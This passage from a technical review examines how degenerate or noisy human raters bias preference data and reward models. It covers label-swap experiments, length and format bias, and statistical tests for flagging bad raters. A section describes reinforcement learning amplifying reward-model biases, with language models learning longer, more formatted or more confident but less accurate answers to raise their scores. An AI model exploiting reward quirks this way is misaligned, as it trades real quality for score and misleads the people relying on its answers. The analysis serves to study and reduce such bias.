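Random label swaps remain the standard test. For instance, *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), which covers both reward models and direct training on the pairs, evaluates its methods on three datasets with 0, 20 and 40 per cent of the labels swapped. A rarer design compares random swaps with swaps that follow a rule. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on Anthropic's data after swapping labels either at random or to favour shorter answers. The figures give the percentage of test pairs that the trained model ranked correctly. Dr. DPO is a variant of DPO designed to resist wrong labels.

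| Labels swapped | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, random | Dr. DPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 51.7 | 65.4 | 62.1 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 54.3 | 64.2 | 49.2 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 54.3 | 62.7 | 48.3 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 52.0 | 58.8 | 44.9 |

Randomly swapping 10 per cent of the preference labels lowered ordinary DPO's score by one point. Swapping 10 per cent based on length lowered it by almost twelve, leaving it close to guessing. If longer and shorter answers win about equally often in the original data, the length-based swaps are roughly what would result if a fifth of the raters always chose the shorter answer. The larger drop is striking, but DPO did better at 20 per cent than at 10, which suggests that individual figures could shift by a few points in a repeat run.

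The protective variant kept most of its accuracy against random swaps. Against length swaps, it stayed accurate when 10 per cent of labels were swapped, but at higher rates it did worse than plain DPO and its accuracy fell below 50 per cent. A method that assumes errors are random can reduce accuracy when the errors all share the same bias. This test's bias towards short answers is also unusual, because people and language models more often favour long ones.

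### Length and format in ordinary reward models

That lean already appears in preference data whose labels nobody has tampered with. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets, then used those models to train language models with reinforcement learning. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions. In Stack, preferences are inferred from upvotes on technical answers. RLCD contains synthetic pairs, made by prompting a model for a good reply and a bad one.

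| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of score with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer before and after training, in tokens | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Wins over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

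The WebGPT column shows that even a slight preference for longer answers in the data can strongly affect a reward model. The longer answer won only 55.7 per cent of the time, which would justify a bonus of about 0.23 points, yet length accounted for much of the variation in the model's scores. Singhal and colleagues attributed this to which pairs were easy for the model to learn. The model never became confident about most pairs. In the pairs where it did, the longer answer had usually won, and its confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where the shorter answer had won.

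If everyone else split evenly, length-rule raters could produce that 55.7 per cent by supplying only 11 per cent of the labels. A slight preference for detail among all the raters would also produce it. The skew is strongest in RLCD, which involved no human raters, so a length skew in a dataset is poor evidence that its raters were cheating.

The last row of the table shows the results of replacing the reward model with a formula that scored an answer only by how close it came to a target length. This is nearly what a reward model would learn if every rater followed a length rule. Language models trained on the formula beat their starting versions about as often as those trained on the learned reward. The judges were also language models and may have preferred long answers. Length alone does not fully explain the wins, because taking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won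 only 48 per cent of the time on WebGPT and 52 per cent on RLCD. Still, the standard evaluation of the time could not distinguish a reward that ignored quality from one that had learned from preferences.

Removing the skew from the data helped more on some datasets than others. Singhal and colleagues dropped pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, the language model trained on the balanced data wrote shorter answers and beat the ordinary version 57 per cent of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6 per cent, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation with length hardly changed.

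A small number of pairs that favour a format can have an even larger effect for their share of the data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed every answer with a given format from a dataset of about 72,000 pairs, then added a few pairs in which the two answers differed only in that format and the formatted one won. They tested the reward models trained on this data on 200 further pairs of the same kind, where an unbiased model should choose the formatted answer half the time. Adding about 100 pairs (0.14 per cent) raised the preference for lists from 51 to 71.5 per cent, and adding about 500 raised it to 77.5 per cent. For bold text, 500 pairs raised the preference from 57.5 to 88 per cent.

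Raters' influence on how a reward model treats a feature depends on their share of the pairs where that feature varies, so this result does not mean that one rater in 150 can corrupt any dataset. The researchers had deleted everything that might have contradicted the added pairs, so every label favoured the format in pairs where the format differed. If the dataset had contained 10,000 pairs in which one answer had a list, with the wins evenly split, 500 more would have moved the balance only to 52 per cent. A handful of raters will be outvoted on a common feature like length, but they may supply most of the evidence on a rare one.

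The same researchers also trained a reward model on the unaltered data. It preferred lists in 92.5 per cent of the test pairs and bold text in 89 per cent, more than the sabotaged versions did. GPT-4 had labelled that dataset, and a version of GPT-4 used as a direct judge picked the bold answer in 89.5 per cent of otherwise identical pairs. Zhang and colleagues found a weaker preference in a large set of votes by human users, where lists appeared in 39 per cent of the preferred answers and 32 per cent of the rejected ones. Raters who paste their pairs into a chatbot may therefore add more format bias than they would by judging for themselves.

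### Swapped labels are not raters

None of these experiments measured the effect of real degenerate raters. Most altered finished datasets by swapping labels or, in Zhang and colleagues' case, adding pairs. Only Gao and colleagues simulated raters who judge pairs by a rule, and they used one kind of rater per dataset, so they did not test a few bad raters among many good ones. They also describe B-Pref, an earlier robotics framework with a wider range of simulated judges, including one that looks only at the last part of what it sees and one that declares a tie whenever the options are close. They considered both unrealistic for text. Neither project includes a judge who follows a length or position rule or approves everything. Researchers do add whole spammers, not just bad labels, when testing ranking models that estimate rater reliability, but those tests measure the effect on rankings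 rather than on reward models.

The difference matters because a real rater's labels are clustered. A degenerate rater who supplies 4 per cent of a dataset may have labelled nearly all the prompts on one subject, leaving the reward model few careful labels to learn from there. If the same number of labels were swapped at random across the dataset, careful labels would outnumber them on every subject.

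Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, studied doubtful labels already in Anthropic's preference data. They trained ten reward models on the data and averaged the ten score differences for each pair. For about a quarter of the pairs, the average went against the recorded label. They then sorted the pairs by this average and trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. On a validation set, the models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing, those trained on the next two were right about half the time, and the rest did better. GPT-4 agreed with only 16 per cent of the labels in the lowest group of a similarly sorted validation set.

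The dataset contains labels that damage a reward model, but nobody knows who gave them or why. Sorting by disagreement also makes these labels look worse than they are. If careless raters had flipped coins, half of their labels would have been right, and the sorting would have put the wrong half in the bottom group. A bottom group full of reversed labels is therefore not evidence that anyone reversed them on purpose. Labels from sincere raters with unusual tastes would end up there too.

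Wu recruited people but used none of their labels in the reward-model experiments. Fifty participants chose between pairs of answers and then explained some of their choices. Four times each, the page showed them the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked, and they failed to object 91 per cent of the time. They also agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56 per cent of pairs. Many of them were probably trying, since about a third of their explanations for the swapped choices matched the answer they had really picked. Their behaviour is a reason to expect unstable labels even from raters who follow no rule.

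A direct test would compare two reward models trained on equal amounts of data, one with and one without the labels of raters already known to follow a rule. It would need a dataset that records which rater gave each label.

### How later training amplifies a small bias

Reinforcement learning can turn a slight lean in a reward model's scores into a strong habit. How far it goes depends on β, here the strength of the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the known solution for a fully trained model:

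new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(score / β).

When two answers are equally good and length-rule raters supply a fifth of the labels, 60% of the labels favor the longer answer, so the reward model scores it ln(1.5), or about 0.41, points higher. If the starting model is equally likely to write either answer and the KL penalty β is 0.1, the fully trained model writes the longer one exp(ln(1.5)/0.1), or about 58, times as often. Real training usually stops well short of this solution, so the figure indicates the direction of the bias rather than predicting its size.

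Random raters are much less of a problem here. They shrink the score differences, but the better answer still scores higher, and the same formula magnifies that difference. Dividing every score by some number is equivalent to multiplying β by that number, so a developer can partly compensate by using a smaller β. Changing β cannot remove a length bonus, because β scales the bonus and the quality difference together.

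On WebGPT, Singhal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning more than doubled the length of answers, and that only 2 per cent of the gain in reward remained when they compared answers of similar length. Tripling the penalty cut the average length from 230 tokens to 120, as the formula would suggest, but barely changed it on the other two datasets.

The training method also affects how much of a reward model's bias the language model picks up. Zhang and colleagues tested three methods with a reward model biased towards bold text and lists. In offline DPO, the language model writes its answers once and then trains on the reward model's choices among them. In iterative DPO and PPO, it keeps writing new answers as it trains, so it can learn that formatting raises its score and use more of it. Both methods produced more bold text and lists than offline DPO. One round of iterative DPO on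 20,000 pairs matched the bias that offline DPO reached with 60,000, and later rounds increased it.

### What happens when a developer removes one bias

A developer who notices the length bonus can subtract it from the score without identifying the raters who caused it. Lamparth and colleagues argue that this may replace one bias with another, which they call reward bias substitution. Surface features tend to be correlated, so when longer responses no longer earn more reward, training can push the language model toward another feature that the reward model also overvalues.

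To demonstrate this, they trained a language model with 3 billion parameters against a widely used reward model and subtracted up to 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, and neither did the rate at which the model gave in to a user who disagreed. Training without the penalty left both confidence and accuracy where they had started.

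That comparison shows that the penalty caused the decline, but not how. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a model trained to be brief drops its hedges, and that reward models favour the resulting more confident answers. The shorter answers may also have left the model less text in which to recall the fact before answering. In either case, a developer who checked only length would have concluded that the penalty worked.

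Two published corrections for length have similar gaps when re-examined. When Lamparth and colleagues pooled the answers to all prompts, one correction reduced the average correlation between score and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five corrected models preferred shorter answers, and in three of them this preference was stronger than their original bias for or against length. Using one of the corrected models to pick the best of several answers to school mathematics problems lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

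The same paper proves that better benchmarks of the usual kind cannot solve this, because they score a reward model on a fixed set of answers, whereas the trained language model writes new ones. The proof constructs four situations that look identical on the fixed set, even to someone who knows the true quality of every answer, and differ only in the language model at the start of training. In the first, the correction improves quality without strengthening another bias. In the second, it improves quality but strengthens another bias. In the third, it strengthens another bias without improving quality, and in the fourth, it lowers quality without strengthening another bias.

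To tell the four apart, researchers can use both the original and the corrected reward model to train a model or select answers, then compare the quality and other features of the results. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy, with two or more starting models. They surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias, and none reported enough to show that a bias had disappeared rather than moved to another feature. Twelve found that the trained model's own answers were of higher quality, but did not check which other features had changed.

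## What can one rater's own answers reveal?

Several tests can identify degenerate raters using only one rater's record, so they work even when no two raters judged the same item. A developer can then remove those raters rather than correct the reward model afterwards. Each test detects only one kind of pattern, so it will miss a rater whose strategy produces a different one.

| Test | Statistic | Catches | Misses |
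|---|---|---|---|
| Constant answers | Share of the commonest answer; longest unbroken run | Rubber-stamping, one fixed rating, always the same side | Random choice, alternation, length rule |
| Side | Share of left choices, with the sides shuffled | Position rule | Random choice, alternation, length rule |
| Length | Share of pairs in which the rater picks the longer answer | Length rule, unless most raters share it | Random choice, position rule |
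| Time | Seconds per item, compared with the amount of text | Fast clicking under any rule | Rule-followers who wait before clicking |
| Repeats | Share of repeated pairs, with the sides swapped, in which the rater picks the same answer again | Random choice, position rule | Length rule and other surface rules |

### Runs and repeating patterns

Whether a long run of identical answers is suspicious depends on the items, because careful raters also produce long runs when most items deserve the same answer. Ba, Mancenido and colleagues (2024), in *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection*, use a standard approximation for the length to expect. If one answer has probability p on each of n items, its longest run averages about log(n(1 − p)), with the logarithm in base 1/p. That gives a run of 5 or 6 for 80 coin flips, and about 12 for a careful rater who judges 80 answers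 of which 80 per cent deserve approval. In a batch of 20 where nine in ten answers deserve approval, one careful rater in eight would approve all of them. The calculation has to use the share of items that deserve approval rather than the rater's own approval rate, because a rubber-stamper's rate is 100 per cent, which would make any run look normal.

Ba and colleagues also look at the order of a worker's answers. A worker who always gives the same answer never switches, an alternator always switches, and a random guesser switches half the time. Their test measures how far a worker's switching is from each of these patterns. To set the cut-offs, they simulated 30,000 careful workers and 30,000 of each kind of spammer, and allowed the test to flag 5 per cent of the careful workers. With about 80 tasks per worker, it missed 0.4 per cent of those who always gave the same answer, 5.5 per cent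 of the alternators and 82 per cent of the random guessers. Even with 2,000 tasks per worker, it missed 44 per cent of the guessers. Guessers are hard to detect this way because the tasks come in random order, so a careful worker's answers also look random if the content of the tasks is ignored.

Ba and colleagues then tried the test on real people, who judged whether two photographs showed the same person. It flagged 29 of 160 workers on MTurk, 10 of 138 on Prolific and 13 of 152 airport security officers who had volunteered. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could check the flagged people's accuracy. It was below average for 22 of the 29 on MTurk, 5 of the 10 on Prolific and 4 of the 13 officers. About half of any randomly chosen group would fall below average, so outside MTurk the flags picked out inaccurate people no better than chance. The researchers doubt that the flagged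 officers were spammers.

### Left choices and longer choices

For the side test, suppose the interface shuffles the answers and a rater picks the left one 120 times in 200. A careful rater would average 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.07. The result is therefore

z = (120 − 100) / 7.07 = 2.83,

and a careful rater would stray that far in one direction or the other only about once in 200 times. The rater probably does lean left, but the lean may be small. If a rater clicks left without looking on a share s of the pairs and judges the rest, the left share is (1 + s)/2, so a left share of 60 per cent corresponds to 20 per cent of blind clicks. The other 80 per cent of this rater's labels may be perfectly good.

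In *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016), Xu, Xiong and colleagues distinguish "bad" raters, who always click the same side, from "ugly" ones, who do so only when they are tired or a pair confuses them. Anyone can spot the bad raters by eye, but detecting the ugly ones requires a statistical test.

A rater's tendency to pick one side may also come from the form. In a study of image quality, Xu and colleagues found 13 people who had clicked on only one side when comparing versions of one image, and all 13 had clicked left. The researchers then checked the platform and found that it selected the left button by default. If a developer had only banned those 13 people, the default would soon have produced more raters like them.

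The length test needs a different baseline, because longer answers often deserve to win. If the whole pool of raters picks the longer answer 60 per cent of the time, a typical rater would do so in 120 pairs out of 200, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.6 × 0.4), or 6.93. For someone who picks it 160 times,

z = (160 − 120) / 6.93 = 5.8.

Chance doesn't plausibly explain how often this rater chose the longer response, but neither does a pure length rule, which would have produced 200 longer choices. The rater may be applying the rule to half the pairs and judging the rest as other raters do. They may also read everything and value detail more than most people do, or have received a batch of prompts that called for long answers. The z-score shows only that this rater differs from the pool. It also depends on the pool being sound, because if most raters followed a length rule, the careful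 ones would get the suspicious scores.

### A regression on quality and length together

A better test asks whether the rater still responds to quality once length has had its say. For each rater, the analyst fits

P(rater picks A) = σ(a + b × quality difference + c × length difference),

where A is the answer on the left, a measures the pull of that side, b the response to quality and c the pull of length. The warning sign is a value of b near zero.

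Suppose two raters each judged 200 pairs, and the longer answer was better in 120 of them and worse in 80. Both raters picked the longer answer 160 times.

| | Longer answer picked when better (of 120) | Longer answer picked when worse (of 80) | Better answer picked | Quality coefficient b | Length coefficient c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater X | 112 | 48 | 72% | 1.12 | 1.52 |
| Rater Y | 96 | 64 | 56% | 0 | 1.39 |

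The coefficients count quality as +1 when the longer answer is better and −1 when it is worse, and leave out which side the answer appeared on. The length test gives both raters the same z of 5.8. But Rater Y picks the longer answer 80 per cent of the time whether or not it is better, while Rater X picks it 93 per cent of the time when it is better and 60 per cent when it is worse. Rater X is slightly more biased towards length than Rater Y but still supplies useful labels. Rater Y's labels add no information about quality beyond a word count, even though most of them are right.

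The uncertainty around b matters as much as its value. With 200 pairs, the 95 per cent interval for Rater Y runs from about −0.35 to 0.35, which rules out anything like Rater X's response. With 20 pairs, the interval would be about three times as wide, and a coefficient near zero would mean very little. If a rater picked the longer answer all 200 times, the ordinary fit would fail because c would grow without limit. The analyst would then need to penalize large coefficients or use a plain table of counts like the one above.

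The harder problem is where the quality score comes from. Expert scores are best but expensive. A reward model's scores are cheap, but they may contain the length bonus that the analyst is trying to separate out, and they should not come from a model trained on the labels of the rater under test. Errors in the score also pull b towards zero for everyone, so it makes more sense to compare a rater's coefficient with those of other raters than with a fixed cut-off. And a low b shows only that the rater ignores quality as the score defines it, which a sincere person with unusual tastes might also do. (Some ranking models, such as the FactorBT model that Shejole and colleagues describe, estimate each rater's bias terms together with the answers' scores.)

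### Answer times

Two answers of 300 words each take nearly two and a half minutes to read at 250 words a minute. A rater who chooses between them in ten seconds has not read both, though they may have seen enough to choose if one answer opens with an obvious mistake. A rater's average time is therefore a weaker clue than how their time varies with the length of the answers. A rater who reads will usually take longer over long answers, unlike one who always clicks the left answer.

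Ba and colleagues use time only as supporting evidence, because some people do good work quickly. When they kept only flagged workers who were also faster than average, the share with below-average accuracy rose from 22 of 29 to 15 of 18 on MTurk. On Prolific it went from 5 of 10 to 2 of 5, so adding speed did not help there. They advise against using time at all when the task has a time limit, because honest workers then hurry too. Anyone who knows about the check can also defeat it by leaving the page open before clicking.

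### Repeated pairs with the sides swapped

In the repeat test, a rater judges the same pair again later in the batch, with the answers on opposite sides. A rater who chooses at random picks the same answer half the time. One who always clicks left picks the other answer every time, but would look perfectly consistent without the swap. A rater who always picks the longer answer is unaffected by the swap and scores 100 per cent, higher than almost any careful rater.

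*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used both swapped repeats and pairs of identical answers in a study where eight people judged how similar two answers were. Identical pairs would also work in preference data if the form has a tie option, since anyone who prefers one of two identical answers isn't comparing them.

The number of repeated pairs a test needs depends on how consistently careful raters repeat their choices. Suppose the developer wants to fail at most 5 per cent of careful raters and pass at most 5 per cent of coin-flippers. If careful raters repeat their choice 90 per cent of the time, 13 repeated pairs are enough. If they repeat it only 68 per cent of the time, as participants did in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the test needs about 80. The 68 per cent figure counts a change from a preference to a tie as a failure, but even when participants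 had first called one answer much better, they preferred it again in only 74 per cent of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise found that typical raters in PRISM often scored similar prompts inconsistently. Requiring 90 per cent consistency would therefore exclude many honest raters.

### Gold questions

A gold question is an item whose right answer the developer already knows, hidden among the ordinary ones. Unlike a repeated question, it can expose a rater who is consistently wrong. Shejole and colleagues say that testing raters on gold questions is the default on many platforms, though it is costly.

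Gold questions are hard to write for preference data because many pairs have no clear winner. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a good gold question has a near-certain answer and looks like any other item. They score candidate pairs with a reward model and keep those with the largest gap between the two answers' scores. On most of six public datasets, the higher-scored answer matched the human label in more than 90 per cent of the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps. They suggest having people check the selection and using a few tens of gold questions, up to about a hundred.

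The researchers compared realistic gold pairs with the attention checks that surveys use to catch careless responding, such as "Please select the first option". Ninety people on Prolific took part. For each kind of question, the researchers compared how accurately people judged ordinary pairs if they had answered every gold question correctly and if they had missed at least one. The difference in accuracy was larger with the realistic gold pairs. An instruction to pick the first option is easy to notice, so it mostly tests whether someone is looking at the screen.

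Singhal and colleagues found that reward models can be most confident where the longer answer won, so gold pairs chosen by a reward model's confidence may include few where the longer answer is wrong. A rater who always picks the longer answer would pass such a test. The next table gives the number of gold pairs needed to separate that rater from a careful one who gets 90 per cent right, with an error rate of at most 5 per cent in each direction.

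| Gold pairs in which the longer answer is right | Gold pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 13 |
| 60% | 24 |
| 70% | 41 |
| 80% | More than 130 |
| 90% | No number is enough |

With 13 pairs and a pass mark of 10, the careful rater fails 3.4 per cent of the time and the rule-follower passes 4.6 per cent. The same test would also detect coin-flippers and, if the sides are shuffled, raters who always click left, since they also get half the pairs right on average.

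Scoring the pairs in which the longer answer is plainly worse separately from the rest helps. A rater who always picks the longer answer gets all of these pairs wrong, while a careful rater would miss three in a row only once in a thousand times. Three pairs usually won't catch someone who picks the longer answer on half the pairs and judges the rest carefully, because that rater would miss all three only 17 per cent of the time.

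When raters judge one answer at a time, the gold questions must include bad answers, since a rater who approves everything gets the good ones right. The checks in *Play Favorites* (2025) were all bad answers. Some belonged to a different prompt, some had the words of each sentence in reverse order, and others lacked up to a third of their characters. Scrambled text is obvious, so it exposes raters who don't look at the answers. A fluent answer to the wrong question also exposes those who skim. Accuracy on these checks was over 97 per cent in the final data, but by then the researchers had removed anyone who failed repeatedly and had others redo their work.

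Raters can also learn to recognise gold questions. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that when a large batch contains only a few, workers can work together to identify them and answer only those carefully. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes the same risk when a small set of gold questions is reused. It also cites a rule of thumb from Liu, Steyvers and Ihler's *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* that the number of gold questions should be about the square root of the number of labels each worker provides, or 20 for 400 labels. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler were estimating quantities such as prices, and used gold questions to correct each worker's errors. Catching a rule-follower is a different purpose, and the number of gold questions in the table above doesn't depend on how many labels the rater provides.

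### False accusations when thousands of raters take the test

A result that is strong evidence against one rater can be unremarkable in a large workforce. Suppose a developer tests 5,000 raters on 200 pairs each, and 100 of them click left blindly on a fifth of their pairs. A cut-off that wrongly flags 5 per cent of careful raters catches about 80 of the 100 but also flags 245 of the 4,900 careful ones, so about three quarters of the flags are wrong.

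The developer could require that the chance of even one false accusation stay below 5 per cent. It would then flag only raters who chose left at least 132 times out of 200, which a careful person would do once in 100,000 times. This cut-off would catch only about 5 of the 100.

Xu and colleagues take a middle course between the two by controlling the false-discovery rate, the expected share of unbiased raters among those flagged. Their model treats each comparison as the difference between two items' scores, plus the rater's position bias, plus noise. It assumes the bias is zero for most raters. A penalty initially holds every rater's estimated bias at zero. As the procedure relaxes the penalty, the raters whose answers show the strongest apparent bias are the first to get nonzero estimates.

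To decide where to stop, the method gives every rater a "knockoff", an artificial variable with the same statistical relations to the rest of the data as the rater's real position variable but no true connection to the answers. The real variable and the knockoff are equally likely to come out first for a careful rater, while the real variable usually comes out first for a biased one. The number of raters whose knockoff comes out first therefore estimates how many careful raters are among those whose real variable does. The procedure flags as many raters as it can while keeping that estimate below 10 per cent of those flagged, or whatever limit the developer chose. The developer doesn't have to guess in advance how many raters are biased.

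In simulations with 100 unbiased raters and 50 who leaned to one side on 10 to 40 per cent of pairs, the method found between 48 and 50 of the biased raters on average. Between 10 and 13 per cent of the raters it flagged were unbiased, against a target of 10 per cent. Real data is a harder test because the simulated raters leaned in the way the model assumes. In real data, the method flagged 17 of 94 people who judged which of two faces was older, 6 of 346 who compared the difficulty of texts, and 36 of 340 who compared universities.

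Nobody knows which of those flags were correct, and a few look doubtful. One person flagged in the university data had made only one comparison, and another had split their answers 13 to 9. But correcting for the flagged raters in the face data moved the final ranking closer to the people's true ages.

The method also works better than a simple cutoff on how often a rater clicks left. Two people in the text study each clicked left six times out of six. One agreed with the overall ranking five times and the other three times, and the method flagged only the second. Like the regression above, the method uses the items' scores, which come from the whole pool of raters. Replacing side with length should give a similar test for length rules, but Xu and colleagues tested only position.

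### Expert checks, self-consistency and pay

Instead of writing gold questions, a company can have an expert relabel a sample of each rater's work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculate how large the sample has to be. In their model, a rater judges a pair carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. The chance of matching the expert is then

P(match) = (1 + kη) / 2,

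where k measures how far careful people and the expert share clear preferences. If 70 per cent of careful people prefer A, and the expert would also choose A with probability 0.7, k is 4 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16. A rater who is always careful then matches the expert on 58 per cent of such pairs, and one who is careful 80 per cent of the time on 56.4 per cent. Telling those two apart with 5 per cent errors would take about ten thousand checks. With pairs that split 95 to 5, it would take about 190.

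Real datasets contain both close and clear pairs. In three of the four that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, most pairs were close, so even the best possible test needed between 100 and 500 checked labels per rater. The fourth had clearer preferences and needed far fewer. The researchers point out that if a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, a company that can afford to have experts check several hundred of them might as well have the experts do the labelling.

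Their alternative is to have the rater judge some pairs twice. The formula stays the same, except that k now depends on how reliably a careful rater repeats a choice. If careful raters always repeated their choices, k would be 1. If they repeated them 68 per cent of the time, k would be 0.36, still more than twice the 0.16 for an expert check on the 70–30 pairs. Repeats also need no expert and do not penalise a rater for having different tastes. In the researchers' calculations, repeats beat expert checks over a wide range of sample sizes, most clearly where the pairs were close.

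The same paper applies this to two ways of paying raters, a bonus for reaching a pass mark and pay that rises in proportion to the score. Under a bonus, raters gain nothing from taking more care than they need to make a pass likely, and the more answers the company checks, the closer to the pass mark they can safely aim. The company therefore does worse than it would if it could see each rater's effort directly. With n checks, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under a bonus and 1/n under proportional pay. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts it to about 44 per cent of its original size under a bonus and 25 per cent under proportional pay. No pay scheme shrinks it faster than proportional pay. These theorems assume that raters dislike risk, know how the scheme works and choose their effort accordingly. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove a similar result for bonuses that depend on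 gold questions.

Both papers model carelessness as coin-flipping, but the advice on pay changes if careless raters follow a rule instead. Someone who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, so pay in proportion to self-consistency would reward them more than a careful rater who repeats 68 or even 90 per cent of their choices. A careful rater who noticed this would have a reason to adopt the rule. Pay in proportion to the score on gold pairs would avoid the problem if the longer answer were wrong in half of them, because always picking it would then earn no more than flipping a coin.

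## What does agreement with other raters reveal?

When several people have judged the same pairs, an analyst can compare their choices as well as test each rater's own record. Careful raters should agree more often than chance because they all respond to the quality of the same answers. But raters who share a habit also agree, and the common measures differ in how well they separate these two causes of agreement.

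### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two raters gave the same label. To score one rater, the analyst counts that rater's matches with everyone else who judged the same items, then divides by the number of comparisons. *CROWDLAB* (Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller, 2022) uses this score as one step in weighting raters.

Some analysts count matches with the majority instead, which inflates bad raters' scores if the majority includes their own vote. Suppose two careful raters agree on 68 per cent of pairs and a third rater flips coins. The coin-flipper matches each of the others half the time but matches the three-person majority 66 per cent of the time, because the coin-flipper's vote decides the majority whenever the other two split.

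Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two raters would match if each kept their own label frequencies but ignored the items. A rater's score is their average kappa across partners, weighted by the number of items they share with each.

Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement:

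α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement.

Alpha's expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from the whole pool would differ. Alpha works with missing labels and can weight large gaps on a rating scale more heavily than small ones. Because it describes the whole pool, the analyst scores one rater by recalculating it without that rater and seeing how much it changes.

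### A rubber-stamper among careful raters

Suppose two careful raters each approve 90 per cent of answers and agree on 86 per cent. By chance alone they would agree on 82 per cent, both approving 81 per cent and both rejecting 1 per cent. A rubber-stamper who approves every answer would agree with each of them on 90 per cent, which is more than they agree with each other.

| Raters compared | Raw agreement | Expected by luck | Kappa |
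|---|---|---|---|
| Two careful raters | 86% | 82% | 0.22 |
| Rubber-stamper and careful rater | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Two rubber-stampers | 100% | 100% | Undefined (0/0) |

The rubber-stamper has the highest raw agreement but a kappa of zero. Alpha is also low with the rubber-stamper included. If all three people judge every answer, removing the rubber-stamper raises alpha from 0.09 to 0.22 but lowers average raw agreement from 89 to 86 per cent. A developer who used average raw agreement to decide whom to drop would therefore keep the rubber-stamper.

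Not every correction for a common label solves this. Goh and colleagues weight each rater by 1 − (1 − s)/(1 − A), where s is the rater's raw agreement with others and A is how often the most common label matches the majority. Since A is the same for everyone, the weights rank raters exactly as raw agreement does. (Their final quality score also uses a classifier's predictions, so it need not repeat that ranking.)

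Kappa can be low even for careful raters when most labels are the same. The two careful raters score only 0.22, so a fixed cut-off of 0.4 would exclude them both. In 100 shared answers they would both reject only about three, so their kappa depends heavily on a few items. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes a real case with language models as judges. The judges agreed 84.3 per cent of the time on whether retrieved documents supported an answer, but they labelled 86 per cent of answers fully supported. The agreement expected by chance was therefore about 75 per cent, which puts kappa a little below 0.4.

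Rubber-stampers can even raise a pooled agreement statistic. Ba and colleagues cite earlier work in which spammers inflated kappa, and the way the developer assigns items can produce this effect. Suppose careful raters approve half of the answers and agree on 70 per cent, for an alpha of 0.4. If two rubber-stampers approve everything in one half of the dataset and two careful raters judge the other half, alpha for the whole dataset is 0.6. Alpha estimates chance agreement from the pooled labels, which are mixed, so it treats the rubber-stampers' perfect agreement as if all their answers were good. Calculating kappa separately for each pair of raters avoids this.

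### A length-rule rater among careful raters

Suppose the longer answer is better in 65 per cent of pairs, and careful raters pick the better answer 80 per cent of the time, making their mistakes independently. Two careful raters then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent.

A length-rule rater agrees with a careful one when the longer answer is better and the careful rater is right, or when it is worse and the careful rater is wrong:

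0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 59 per cent.

The gap is 9 points. For it to equal three standard errors of the length-rule rater's score, the analyst needs

n = 9 × 0.59 × 0.41 / 0.09² ≈ 270 shared comparisons.

A coin-flipper, who agrees with careful raters only half the time, needs about 70. Both figures are for an analyst who already knows the careful raters' usual score from a large pool.

Raters who follow the same length rule agree with each other on every pair. If they make up more than 18 per cent of the pool, their average agreement with all other raters is higher than the careful raters', so a developer who removes the raters with the lowest agreement will remove the careful ones first. Kappa calculated on left and right choices doesn't change this ranking. When the sides are shuffled, every rater picks left about half the time, so the agreement expected by chance is about 50 per cent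 between any two raters.

Recoding each choice as "longer" or "shorter" helps, because a rater who chooses by length then gives the same label every time, like a rubber-stamper.

| Raters compared | Raw agreement | Kappa on left/right | Kappa on longer/shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two careful raters | 68% | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Length-rule and careful rater | 59% | 0.18 | 0 |
| Two length-rule raters | 100% | 1 | Undefined (0/0) |
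| Coin-flipper and careful rater | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Careful raters lose almost nothing from the recoding, even though they pick the longer answer 59 per cent of the time. But the analyst has to suspect length beforehand, and repeat the exercise for lists, confident tone and any other feature that raters might share a preference for.

### Splitting the variation between raters and items

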